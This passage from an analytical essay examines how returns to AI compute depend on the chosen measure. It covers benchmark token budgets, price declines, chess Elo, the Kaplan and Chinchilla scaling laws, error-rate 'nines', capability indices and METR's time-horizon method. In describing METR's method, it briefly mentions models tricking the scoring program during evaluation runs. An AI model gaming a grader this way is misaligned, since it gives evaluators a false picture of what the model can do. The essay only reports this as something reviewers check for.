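| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Tested budget, tokens | Average gain, points | Gain per tenfold increase | At the tested limit |
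|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 | All six models had flattened |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 | Mixed |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 | All six still rising |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 | Most had flattened |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 12 | Newer models mostly still rising |

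McFadyen and colleagues call growth weak if the score is rising by less than 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens at the tested limit. They calculate this rate from the last doubling of tokens, by subtracting the score at half the limit from the score at the limit and dividing by log₁₀ 2. Growth is therefore weak if the last doubling added less than about 0.3 percentage points.

TerminalBench shows why the range of the input matters. Its gain of 1.3 points is much smaller than the 11.9 on Humanity's Last Exam, but it came from only 37% more tokens. HealthBench gained a third of a point from a 625-fold increase in tokens. The study also includes earlier results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, with a partly different set of models. On a set of hacking puzzles, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. On a long simulated attack, three of five were still improving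 at the budget limit of 100 million tokens.

The gains behind these averages differ widely between models. On FrontierMath, the average gain was 11.7 points with a spread of 11, and the test used only 12 problems. The scoring is also generous, because most benchmarks count a run as a success if any of its answers was right. On Humanity's Last Exam, the extra tokens added 15.5 points when the model was told whether its answers were correct and 8.3 when it wasn't. The lower figure is a better guide for problems whose answers nobody knows yet.

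How a model uses the tokens matters too. Making several shorter attempts helped most on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, and least on tasks where the model works step by step in a software environment. Newer models generally reached higher scores at large budgets and solved harder tasks, so the returns to inference compute depend on the model, much as the returns to training compute depend on the algorithm. Comparing models by tokens can also be misleading, because a larger model may do many more operations per token.

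### The falling price of a fixed score

Some of the most dramatic figures about AI and hardware concern price. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach given scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, as explained in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026). In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of doctoral-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well for $0.0004 a question. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) puts that fall at roughly 725-fold.

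None of this is a return to hardware, because Roodman's measure keeps performance fixed and lets the algorithm, the chips and the seller's profit margin all change. Suppose a buyer spends D dollars on a question, each dollar buys h operations, and algorithms multiply their effect by A. Then

P = k × (A × h × D)^a.

If P stays fixed, A × h × D must stay fixed too, so the cost D falls by the same factor as A × h rises, whatever the elasticity a is. With a 13-fold fall in price over a year, a buyer who kept spending the same amount could therefore get 14% more performance if the elasticity were 0.05, or 169 times as much if it were 2.

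Hardware contributes to the fall in prices. Chip performance per dollar rises about 1.49-fold a year, so if prices follow the cost of chips, everything else must account for the remaining factor of about 8.7 a year. On a logarithmic scale, chips account for roughly a sixth of the fall.

How fast prices fall also depends heavily on what is being priced. An earlier study, Epoch AI's *AI inference price trends*, found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the performance level. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) used posted prices from 86 providers and found that prices for the same models fell about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, the fall was about 52%. The price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models' token use grew faster than token prices fell.

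Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* helps explain how a company could spend more on AI each year even while last year's tasks become almost free. The cost of an existing capability falls quickly, but newly solvable tasks often need many more steps, so spending can rise if the company keeps giving its models harder work.

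## The same results as test scores, error rates and ratings

Even with the measure of input settled, the same results can show steady gains, multiplying gains or almost no gains, depending on whether someone reports a rating, the odds of winning or a percentage. Chess is a useful first example because one formula converts between all three.

### Chess ratings and the odds of winning

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, collected ratings for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, along with the number of positions each program could examine per second. Ten times the computing power went with an Elo rating 242 points higher. Elo ratings measure a player's strength on a scale where a fixed difference in points means fixed odds of winning:

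odds = 10^(difference / 400).

A lead of 242 rating points gives the stronger program odds of about 4 to 1, or an expected score of about 80% if a draw counts as half a win. The table covers one program and four successive tenfold increases in its computing power.

| Computing power | Rating gained | Odds against the original program | Expected score against the original program |
|---|---|---|---|
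| 1 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 to 1 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 to 1 | 99.6% |

All three columns describe the same games. The rating rises logarithmically, and the odds follow a power law with an elasticity of 242/400, or about 0.6. The expected score flattens, gaining 30 percentage points from the first tenfold increase and about 1 from the fourth.

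*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes the odds of winning a game as a lottery, an analogy it credits to Ord. Each player holds some tickets, and a single draw decides the game. A program with ten times the computing power holds about four times as many tickets, and its Elo rating is the logarithm of the number of tickets it holds.

The expected score also depends heavily on the opponent. In July 2021 the best program, Stockfish, had a rating of 3547, which was 665 points above the highest rating any human had reached. Its expected score against that player at his peak was therefore about 98%. Another tenfold increase in computing power would raise this to about 99.5%, a gain of less than 2 percentage points. The same improvement would raise its expected score against its own earlier version by about 30 percentage points, from 50% to about 80%.

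Thompson and colleagues also fitted a power law to the ratings themselves and got an exponent of 0.05 for chess, compared with 0.6 for odds. The lower figure means very little because Elo ratings, like IQ scores, have no natural zero. Moving the zero would change the exponent for ratings but not the one for odds.

The 242 points probably include some progress in algorithms, because the study compares programs from different decades. Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings, but software also improved over the same years. Thompson and colleagues cite a finding that a modern program could have played at Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 computer. The figure is still plausible, because the team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov, expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in speed.

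A program that searches ahead should also show logarithmic returns. If each player has ten possible moves per turn, looking one turn further takes ten times as many evaluations, so searching steadily deeper requires exponentially more compute.

Learning systems show a similar pattern. According to Fogelson and colleagues, experiments with the board games Hex, Pentago and Connect Four found that the odds of winning follow a power law in training compute. In one of these studies, more inference compute eventually stopped raising Elo ratings. For Go, Thompson and colleagues found a gain of 246 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, almost the same as for chess, but computing power accounted for only 49% of the variation.

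### Weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues also found straight lines when they plotted results against the logarithm of computing power in three more practical fields. At the US weather agency, each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a drop of a third of a degree Fahrenheit in the error of three-day temperature forecasts. The error fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. This trend can't continue indefinitely, because about nine more tenfold increases would bring the error to zero.

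Scores for predicting the folded shapes of proteins rose by 6.7 points on a 100-point scale with each tenfold increase in computing. That estimate comes from only five data points, because few teams reported how much computing they used.

The largest gain was in oil exploration, where BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling rose by 43 percentage points per tenfold increase in computing power. That figure adjusts for the easiest sites running out, which lowered the rate by 14 points a year. BP's computing power grew about 70% a year, which would have added only about 10 points a year, less than the loss from the easiest sites running out. The 43-point figure could be well off, because both trends ran steadily through the same years and their effects are hard to separate.

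Learned models have since changed protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. Two of the five protein data points already come from neural networks, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, which learned from known protein structures. By 2021 the best score was 92, which left little room on the scale for further gains. In weather forecasting, neural networks trained on decades of past weather can now produce a forecast in minutes on a single chip, while the older method solves physical equations on a supercomputer. These networks use most of their compute in training, so the older relationship between a weather agency's computing power and its accuracy is a poor guide to what more compute would do for them.

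### Loss and its floor

Language models have their own standard score, loss. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3.

The exponent of 0.05 that Ord used comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. When they divided compute well between a larger model and more training, loss was proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute. Doubling compute therefore cuts loss by only about 3.4%, and halving loss takes a million-fold increase.

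Halving the loss from 6 to 3 raises the typical probability of the correct token 20-fold, from about 0.25% to 5%. Measured by that probability, the elasticity over the same range is about 0.22, more than four times the elasticity measured by loss.

Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it would have to flatten before loss reached zero, because text is never completely predictable. Even a perfect model couldn't always predict the next word of a story.

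Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, estimated this floor from more than 400 models. Their formula, often called the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they went on to train, is

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 1.69 is the irreducible loss, which would remain even for an ideal predictor. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, which comes from having too small a model and too little training.

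Halving the second term takes 2^(1/0.34), or 7.7, times as many parameters, and halving the third takes 2^(1/0.28), or 11.9, times as many training tokens. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so halving the reducible loss takes 7.7 × 11.9, or about 90, times the compute.

The figures of 90 times and a million times can't be compared directly because they are for different quantities. For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a loss of about 1.94, of which 0.25 is reducible. With 90 times the compute, the reducible part would halve and the total would fall by about 6%. No amount of compute could halve the total, because half of 1.94 is below the floor of 1.69.

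Researchers can't observe the floor directly, and the reducible loss is sensitive to their estimate of it. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed 240 of the original data points from a published chart and found that the formula fitted them badly. The original fitting procedure had stopped too early, and the published exponents were too coarsely rounded. The corrected formula has a floor of 1.82 and exponents of 0.348 and 0.366, so halving the reducible loss takes about 49 times the compute. For Chinchilla, the two formulas give almost the same total loss, 1.94 and 1.97, but the reducible part is only 0.16 under the corrected formula.

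Neither formula is guaranteed to hold far beyond the data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes scaling laws as local empirical models because different ranges can have different slopes. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula's predictions get worse as the compute gap grows between the fitted models and the predicted ones.

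### Ord's scaling paradox

In his Forethought essay *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord argues that AI scaling is both shockingly impressive and shockingly unimpressive. It is impressive because larger models brought rapid progress on a huge range of tasks. GPT-3's writing was clearly better than GPT-2's and seemed to capture concepts that the smaller model had missed.

The results look less impressive given the compute they required. GPT-3 took about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Ord points out that in most of life, people would expect some improvement from 70 times the resources. Computer scientists usually take exponentially growing resource requirements, like those behind the straight line in OpenAI's o1 chart, as a sign of brute force.

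Ord finds the 2020 scaling law only somewhat better. If accuracy is the reciprocal of loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy. That is slower than exponential growth, but practical algorithms rarely involve powers above 3. He also thought that better algorithms had reduced the compute needed by a constant factor without changing how it grows with accuracy. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest this isn't always true, since the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM widened with scale.

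His own reconciliation is that the answer depends on whether progress is measured per year or per dollar. The scaling laws are remarkably smooth, but they reliably predict poor returns. Early enthusiasts such as Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei could reasonably be excited anyway, because a large company could afford to spend thousands of times more than anyone had yet spent on an experiment, and the possible benefits were enormous.

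Ord also allows that financial returns might grow much faster than technical scores. If they were more than proportional to resources, this would explain why a few companies each invest as much as they can. Scaling might even produce systems that can improve themselves, which would be valuable no matter how inefficiently they were made.

This reconciliation seems right, though how unimpressive the returns look depends more on the choice of scale than the essay suggests. Along a straight line like the one in the o1 chart, equal steps in percentage correct are growing steps in the odds of a right answer. A rise from 50% to 60% correct multiplies the odds by 1.5, from 1 to 1.5, while a rise from 80% to 90% multiplies them by 2.25, from 4 to 9.

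Ord also considers the Chinchilla results worse than those from 2020, because the curve of loss against compute bends away from a power law. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that bend comes from the floor, which is the loss that no model could avoid. Subtracting the floor leaves a power law with an exponent of about 0.15, three times the 2020 figure, so the Chinchilla results look better than the 2020 ones when the unavoidable loss is excluded. Returns still diminish steeply by this measure, since halving the avoidable loss takes 90 times the compute.

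### Percentage correct and the number of nines

Most benchmarks report the percentage of questions that a model answers correctly. This percentage usually follows an S-shaped curve when plotted against the logarithm of compute, flat near 0 and 100 and steep in between. Fogelson and colleagues derive the shape from the scaling law for loss.

Let L be the reducible loss. Ignoring the floor, a model produces each correct token with a probability of about e^−L. If an answer needs T correct tokens, and the model's chances of getting each one right are independent, then

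accuracy = (e^−L)^T = e^(−LT).

Reducible loss follows a power law, L = A × C^−α, so

accuracy = exp(−A × T × C^−α).

Against the logarithm of C, this is an S-shaped curve called a Gompertz function. When LT is small, e^(−LT) is close to 1 − LT, so the error rate ε is roughly LT. Taking logarithms gives

ln(1/ε) ≈ α × ln C − ln(A × T),

which is a straight line in ln C. The error rate keeps falling by the same factor for each multiplication of compute, even while accuracy seems to have stalled.

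With the original Chinchilla exponents, α is about 0.15, so halving the reducible loss takes 90 times as much compute. Each row of the next table is one halving below the row above. The number of nines is −log₁₀ ε, which is 1 at 90% accuracy, 2 at 99% and 3 at 99.9%. The first row assumes LT is 4.

| Compute | Accuracy | Points gained | Error rate | Number of nines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | | 98.2% | 0.01 |
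| 90 | 13.5% | 11.7 | 86.5% | 0.06 |
| 90² | 36.8% | 23.3 | 63.2% | 0.20 |
| 90³ | 60.7% | 23.9 | 39.3% | 0.41 |
| 90⁴ | 77.9% | 17.2 | 22.1% | 0.66 |
| 90⁵ | 88.2% | 10.4 | 11.8% | 0.93 |
| 90⁶ | 93.9% | 5.7 | 6.1% | 1.22 |

The straight line appears only towards the bottom of the table, where the error rate nearly halves with every row and each row adds almost 0.3 nines. Near the top, the error rate barely moves, even though the reducible loss halves just as regularly. Someone who looked only at accuracy would think the returns had first risen and then collapsed.

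The derivation explains the shape better than it predicts scores. Many questions have several acceptable answers, and a model can recover from a poor choice of word. Guessing gets about 25% on a test with four options per question, and mistakes in the answer key can keep even a perfect model below 100%. All-or-nothing scoring can make smooth progress look like a sudden jump.

Which of these scales matters depends on who has to deal with the errors. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% adds less than a percentage point, but it leaves a person who corrects the mistakes with a tenth of the work. A model that errs a tenth as often at each step can also complete tasks with about ten times as many steps. Fewer errors don't always mean less harm, because more capable models may do more damage each time they misbehave, as Fogelson and colleagues point out. If a new model misbehaves half as often but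 causes three times the damage each time, the expected harm rises by half.

Percentage scores can mislead, as in *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025). The essay fits an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On this curve, going from 90% to 95% takes about 5.6 times the compute, and Shukla concludes that scale alone is no longer the path to human-level AI.

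However, going from 90% to 95% halves the error rate. Doing that with 5.6 times the compute would be a far better return than in the table, where halving the error takes 90 times the compute. The later flattening isn't evidence of a wall either, because any curve for a percentage has to flatten. Shukla also uses 0.34 as the exponent for compute, but in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula 0.34 is the exponent for the number of parameters, and the exponent for compute is less than half that.

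### When every answer has to be right

Small differences in accuracy can become large when a user needs consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The questions come in 136 families of four close variants. Each model answered every question six times, and the researchers estimated from the results how often it would get all 16 answers right if it tried each variant in a family four times.

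The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but they averaged only 86% on the stricter measure, which requires 16 right answers out of 16. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon were about 2 points apart on a single try (97.8% and 95.6%) and about 12 points apart on the stricter measure (92.4% and 80.5%). The larger gap is easier to anticipate from the single-try error rates, because Carbon's (4.4%) was twice Astra's (2.2%).

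These results also test whether errors are independent. If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, Astra would get all 16 right about 70% of the time (0.978^16) and Carbon about 49%. Both did much better because a model often fails the same question repeatedly. Across all the models, Kelly and colleagues attribute roughly half the shortfall to questions that a model missed on all six runs. Multiplying a single-try score by itself can therefore make a model look much less consistent than it is.

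The choice of measure also affects the apparent return to inference compute. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from low to high reasoning effort, its rate of getting all 16 answers right rose from 35.3% to 67.6%. Carbon's rose from 63.1% to 80.5%. The chance of getting at least one of the 16 right stayed close to 100% throughout. The extra reasoning would therefore greatly help someone who has to trust every answer, but add almost nothing for someone who can recognise a right answer and try again.

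Even on the stricter measure, the return depends on the task. Carbon's extra reasoning added 42 points on mathematical and symbolic questions but only 3 on visual ones, and a few models gained almost nothing overall. Kelly and colleagues selected questions that some earlier model had got wrong, so the error rates are probably higher than on easy questions in general.

### Capability indices

A benchmark says little about progress once most models score near 0 or near 100. Capability indices avoid this by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind Epoch AI's index. They assume that

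score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a × (capability − difficulty))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope a sets how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. The formula works much like Elo with benchmarks as the opponents, since the odds of a right answer depend on the difference between capability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues estimated the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks.

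Estimated capability rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues compared models within each of three Meta families (Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1). On average, multiplying compute by ten added about 0.39 units of capability. GPT-5 is 1.05 units above GPT-4, so closing that gap without better algorithms would take about 500 times the compute. This estimate is very uncertain, ranging from about 190 times with the steepest of the three families' slopes to about 6,000 times with the shallowest.

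Ho and colleagues estimated the index without using compute, so they didn't build the straight line in directly. But the spacing between models depends on their choice of S-shaped formula, and a different formula could turn the line into a curve. The stronger finding is that the same spacing fits many benchmarks reasonably well. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the index accounts for about 71% of the variation on average. It doesn't capture specialisation. For example, Claude models tend to do better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

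The scale's zero and unit are arbitrary, so ratios between scores are meaningless. Ho and colleagues set zero at the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of common sense in language, and used its slope to fix the unit. GPT-5 scores 2.65 and GPT-4 scores 1.60, but that doesn't make GPT-5 1.66 times as capable. Epoch AI's published index uses the same approach with different numbers.

In 2026, Zhu built a similar index to adjust AI prices for quality. The odds of a right answer are infinite at a score of 100%, so Zhu counts 100% as 99.9%. Counting it as 99.99% would multiply the odds by about ten, even though the model's answers would be the same.

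### Which claims survive a change of scale

Measurement theory classifies scales by how freely someone can renumber them without losing information. A scale's class determines which claims about returns to hardware have a definite meaning.

| Type of scale | Permitted changes | Example | Strongest claim about returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Anything that keeps the order | Places in a race | More compute gives better performance |
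| Interval | A new zero and a new unit | Temperature in Celsius | Each doubling of compute adds the same amount |
| Ratio | A new unit only | Money, hours, number of problems solved | Each doubling of compute multiplies performance by the same factor |

The shape of a curve on an ordinal scale is a convention, as in the IQ example. Describing returns as logarithmic requires at least an interval scale, and calculating an elasticity requires a ratio scale.

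The same number can be on different types of scale depending on what it is used to measure. Percentage correct is a ratio scale for the share of questions answered correctly on a particular test, because zero means none and 80% is twice 40%. It is only an ordinal scale for ability, because replacing some easy questions with hard ones would change the distances between models even if their order stayed the same.

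Elo ratings are an interval scale because differences between them correspond to observable results, but the correspondence depends on which result is chosen. Suppose the chess programs play best-of-three matches instead of single games, with no draws, so the stronger program has to lose two games to lose the match. After four tenfold increases in computing power, its odds of beating the original program are about 23,000 to 1 in a match, compared with 263 to 1 in a single game. The elasticity over the whole range is about 1.1 for matches and 0.6 for single games, so the same programs show increasing returns on one measure and diminishing returns on the other.

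Fogelson and colleagues note that researchers often choose a metric because it ranks models accurately, without requiring the distances between scores to mean anything. Someone who then uses those distances to argue that returns are falling is relying on something the metric wasn't designed to measure. The remedy is to define the units by something outside the test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), from the AI evaluation organisation METR, does this by replacing the abstract ability number with the time people need for a task.

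Ho and colleagues connected their index to METR's measure and found that each unit of capability multiplies the length of task a model can complete by about 40. Combined with the average effect of compute in the three Llama families, this gives task length an elasticity of about 0.62 with respect to training compute. For Llama 3.1 alone, the elasticity is about 0.44, close to Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of 0.45. Whitfill and colleagues also used Llama 3.1 and inferred some of their task lengths from benchmark scores, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation.

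## Measuring performance by the length of task completed

If a model has to get many steps right in a row, halving its error rate roughly doubles the length of task it can finish. An improvement that barely moves a percentage score can therefore look very large when measured by task length. Task length also has a true zero, so its elasticity has a clear meaning.

### From step accuracy to task length

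Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, derive the relation from two simplifying assumptions. The model has the same chance p of getting each step right, whatever happened before, and it never repairs a mistake, so a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing H steps is then p^H. Setting this equal to the required success rate s and taking logarithms gives

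H = ln s / ln p.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | fewer than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Accuracy rises by 9 points, then 0.9, then 0.09 from one row to the next, and the 50% length grows about tenfold each time. This is because −ln p nearly equals the error rate ε when errors are rare, so the 50% length is about 0.69/ε.

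The length of task a model can complete depends heavily on the required success rate, s. A model with 99.9% step accuracy can complete 693 steps at a 50% success rate, but only 10 at 99%. The choice of s doesn't affect the elasticity, because ln s only multiplies the length by a constant.

Sinha and colleagues use the formula to explain how progress can appear to slow when it hasn't. For the 50% length to keep doubling, from 1 step to 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, step accuracy has to rise from 50% to 70.7%, 84.1%, 91.7%, 95.8%, 97.9% and 98.9%. The first doubling requires a gain of 21 percentage points, and the last requires 1. Someone who looked only at single-step accuracy would probably conclude the model had stopped improving.

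### A test with running sums

To test whether real models behave this way, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning and no outside knowledge. The model gets a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with integers from −99 to 99. In each turn it gets one word, looks up that word's number and adds it to a running total.

The researchers tested Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion. They told the models to answer without writing out any reasoning. Every model except the two smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, the largest Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of getting through turn 15 without an error. With a constant accuracy of 99% per step, that chance would have stayed above 50% until turn 69. Falling below 50% by turn 15 implies an average step accuracy of about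 95.5% at most.

The design probably explains some of this. The total starts at zero, so the first step is only a look-up, and the models were much better at looking up or adding alone than at doing both. First-step accuracy therefore overstates how accurate the models are on later steps.

But accuracy also kept falling as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns that the model reads, replacing a chosen share of its past answers with wrong ones. With no errors in the record, accuracy at turn 100 was still below its starting level, so a long record lowers accuracy by itself. Accuracy fell further when the record contained more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. They suggest that training teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another. Making the models larger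 didn't eliminate the effect.

So the assumption of constant, independent accuracy fails. Self-conditioning can't shorten the length that Sinha and colleagues measure, because that length ends at the first mistake and the model has no earlier mistakes to condition on. Only the decline in accuracy that occurs even with a flawless record can shorten it. Self-conditioning matters more in ordinary work, where a mistake may be repairable but makes further mistakes more likely. The formula also assumes that models never repair a mistake, which isn't a safe assumption. Where models do repair mistakes, the formula gives lengths that are too short.

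Models that write out their reasoning before answering were not affected by earlier errors in the record. They could also do far more steps in a single turn, when they received many words at once. DeepSeek-V3 failed at even four steps without written reasoning, while R1, the reasoning model built on it, managed more than 100. Among the leading models of 2025, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 steps and GPT-5 more than 2,100. This suggests a very high return to inference compute, but V3 and R1 also differ in their training, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of inference compute.

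Larger models completed clearly more turns in an unbroken run, and Sinha and colleagues saw no sign of diminishing gains. They declined to fit a scaling law because they had at most four model sizes from one family. Combining several answers from a smaller model didn't reproduce the benefit of a larger one. The study compared models by number of parameters rather than by compute. If a developer doubles both the parameters and the training data, training compute quadruples. Task length that grew in proportion to parameters would then have an elasticity of only 0.5 with respect to compute.

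### How METR measures a time horizon

A running sum is a long task only in a narrow sense, since a team could split up the list and finish quickly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* excludes such cases by defining the work of solving 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair uncovers a new problem.

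METR counts human working time instead of steps, and arrives at a model's time horizon as follows:

1. METR collects tasks that a program can score automatically. The January 2026 version had 228, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as fast as they can. The geometric mean of the successful times becomes the task's human time. Where METR has no reliable times, it usually relies on an expert's estimate.
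3. The model attempts each task six times, with software tools and a limit on tokens and time. Reviewers look for runs in which the model tricked the scoring program.
4. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to the results, which relates the model's chance of success to human time.
5. The human time at which the curve crosses 50% is the time horizon.

If q is the chance of success and t is human time, the curve is

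ln(q / (1 − q)) = α − β × log₂ t.

The fit gives α and β. At q = 0.5 the left side is zero, so the time horizon is t = 2^(α/β). With invented values of α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, and t in minutes, the horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes. For 80% success the left side is ln 4, and the same curve gives a horizon of about 26 minutes.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the model runs. Models usually finish a task several times faster than people do. The people come to each task without background knowledge, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time.

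A model with a horizon of two hours can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

This is strong evidence against applying the step formula to METR's tasks. If GPT-5 failed only through independent slips at a constant rate, its chance of success on these tasks would range from about 40% to 63%. It would succeed in all six runs on fewer than one task in ten, but it did so on a third of them. Some of the tasks must contain an obstacle that GPT-5 couldn't get past. Kelly and colleagues found the same kind of repeated failure on much easier questions.

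### The trend up to November 2026

From 2019 to 2025, the longest time horizon doubled about every seven months. More recent doublings have been quicker, though the pace depends on the tasks. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* replaced a suite of 170 tasks with one of 228. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on the old tasks and 131 on the new ones, and since 2024 it was 109 and 89 days. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulties. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, although the model hadn't changed.

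The best models soon outgrew this suite too, and by May 2026 METR was warning that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), draws on much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report from The Information that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which amounts to a tenfold increase each year, compared with 3.3-fold at the older doubling time of seven months.

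Progress has been less impressive where a program can't check the answer. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes two such tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

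Much of the recent improvement in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. This is much harder when success is vague or slow to confirm, as with choosing a new research direction. The 3.6-month doubling time is therefore best understood as applying to tasks with checkable answers.

### What more compute does to the horizon

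Training compute grows about fivefold a year, so dividing the growth rate of task length by that of compute gives an elasticity of log 10 / log 5, or 1.4. That would mean increasing returns to hardware. But this calculation, like the one from OpenAI's revenue, wrongly attributes to hardware the effects of everything else that changed in the same years.

Whitfill and colleagues have a theory of how compute and algorithms combine. The time horizon Y depends on training compute C and on A, the factor by which algorithms multiply it:

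Y = F(A × C).

Algorithms improve through experiments, which also need compute. If E is the compute that a company uses for experiments, the rate of improvement is proportional to A^(1−b) × E^λ. A positive b means that each further percentage gain is harder to find than the last. When E grows steadily, A eventually grows λ/b times as fast as E. If training and experiments also keep fixed shares of the company's research compute, then

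growth rate of horizon = a × (1 + λ/b) × growth rate of compute,

where a is the elasticity with the algorithm held fixed. The horizon and compute both grew at constant rates from 2019 to 2025. So a must have been constant too, and only a power law has a constant elasticity. The equation also implies that if compute growth halves, so does growth in the horizon.

The constant-growth part of this argument looks weaker than it did in 2025. The doubling time has fallen from seven months to less than four, while Epoch AI still describes training compute since 2020 with a single growth rate. If the elasticity is still 0.45, as the comparison within model families suggested, effective compute would have to grow about 170-fold for the horizon to grow tenfold in a year. Hardware supplies a factor of 5, which leaves a factor of about 34 for everything else. Whitfill and colleagues estimated a factor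 of 3.5 for algorithms. A factor of 34 is within Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 for software progress, but it suggests that something changed. Reasoning models, which use much more compute on each task, are an obvious candidate.

The comparison within model families is better evidence because it doesn't depend on growth over time. It uses 30 data points from Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models on several benchmarks and covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues inferred most of the time horizons from benchmark scores. They measured the Llama models directly on METR's tasks, but less carefully than METR usually does.

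They fitted one slope to all combinations of family and benchmark on logarithmic scales, giving each combination its own starting level. The slope explained 90.6% of the variation that the starting levels did not (R² = 0.906), which is a good fit apart from the levelling at the top.

Whitfill and colleagues think the levelling may come from the balance between model size and data. Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1, from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters, on the same body of text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew. That ratio has probably stayed closer to constant in the models on METR's chart. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate each model's loss, then the least compute needed to reach it. With this adjusted compute, R² rose to 0.949. They still don't consider the result decisive, partly because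 some of the levelling remains.

The scaling law for loss gives a second, much lower estimate. Reducible loss falls roughly as compute to the power 0.15. If the error rate at each step falls at the same pace, and the 50% length is 0.69/ε, then

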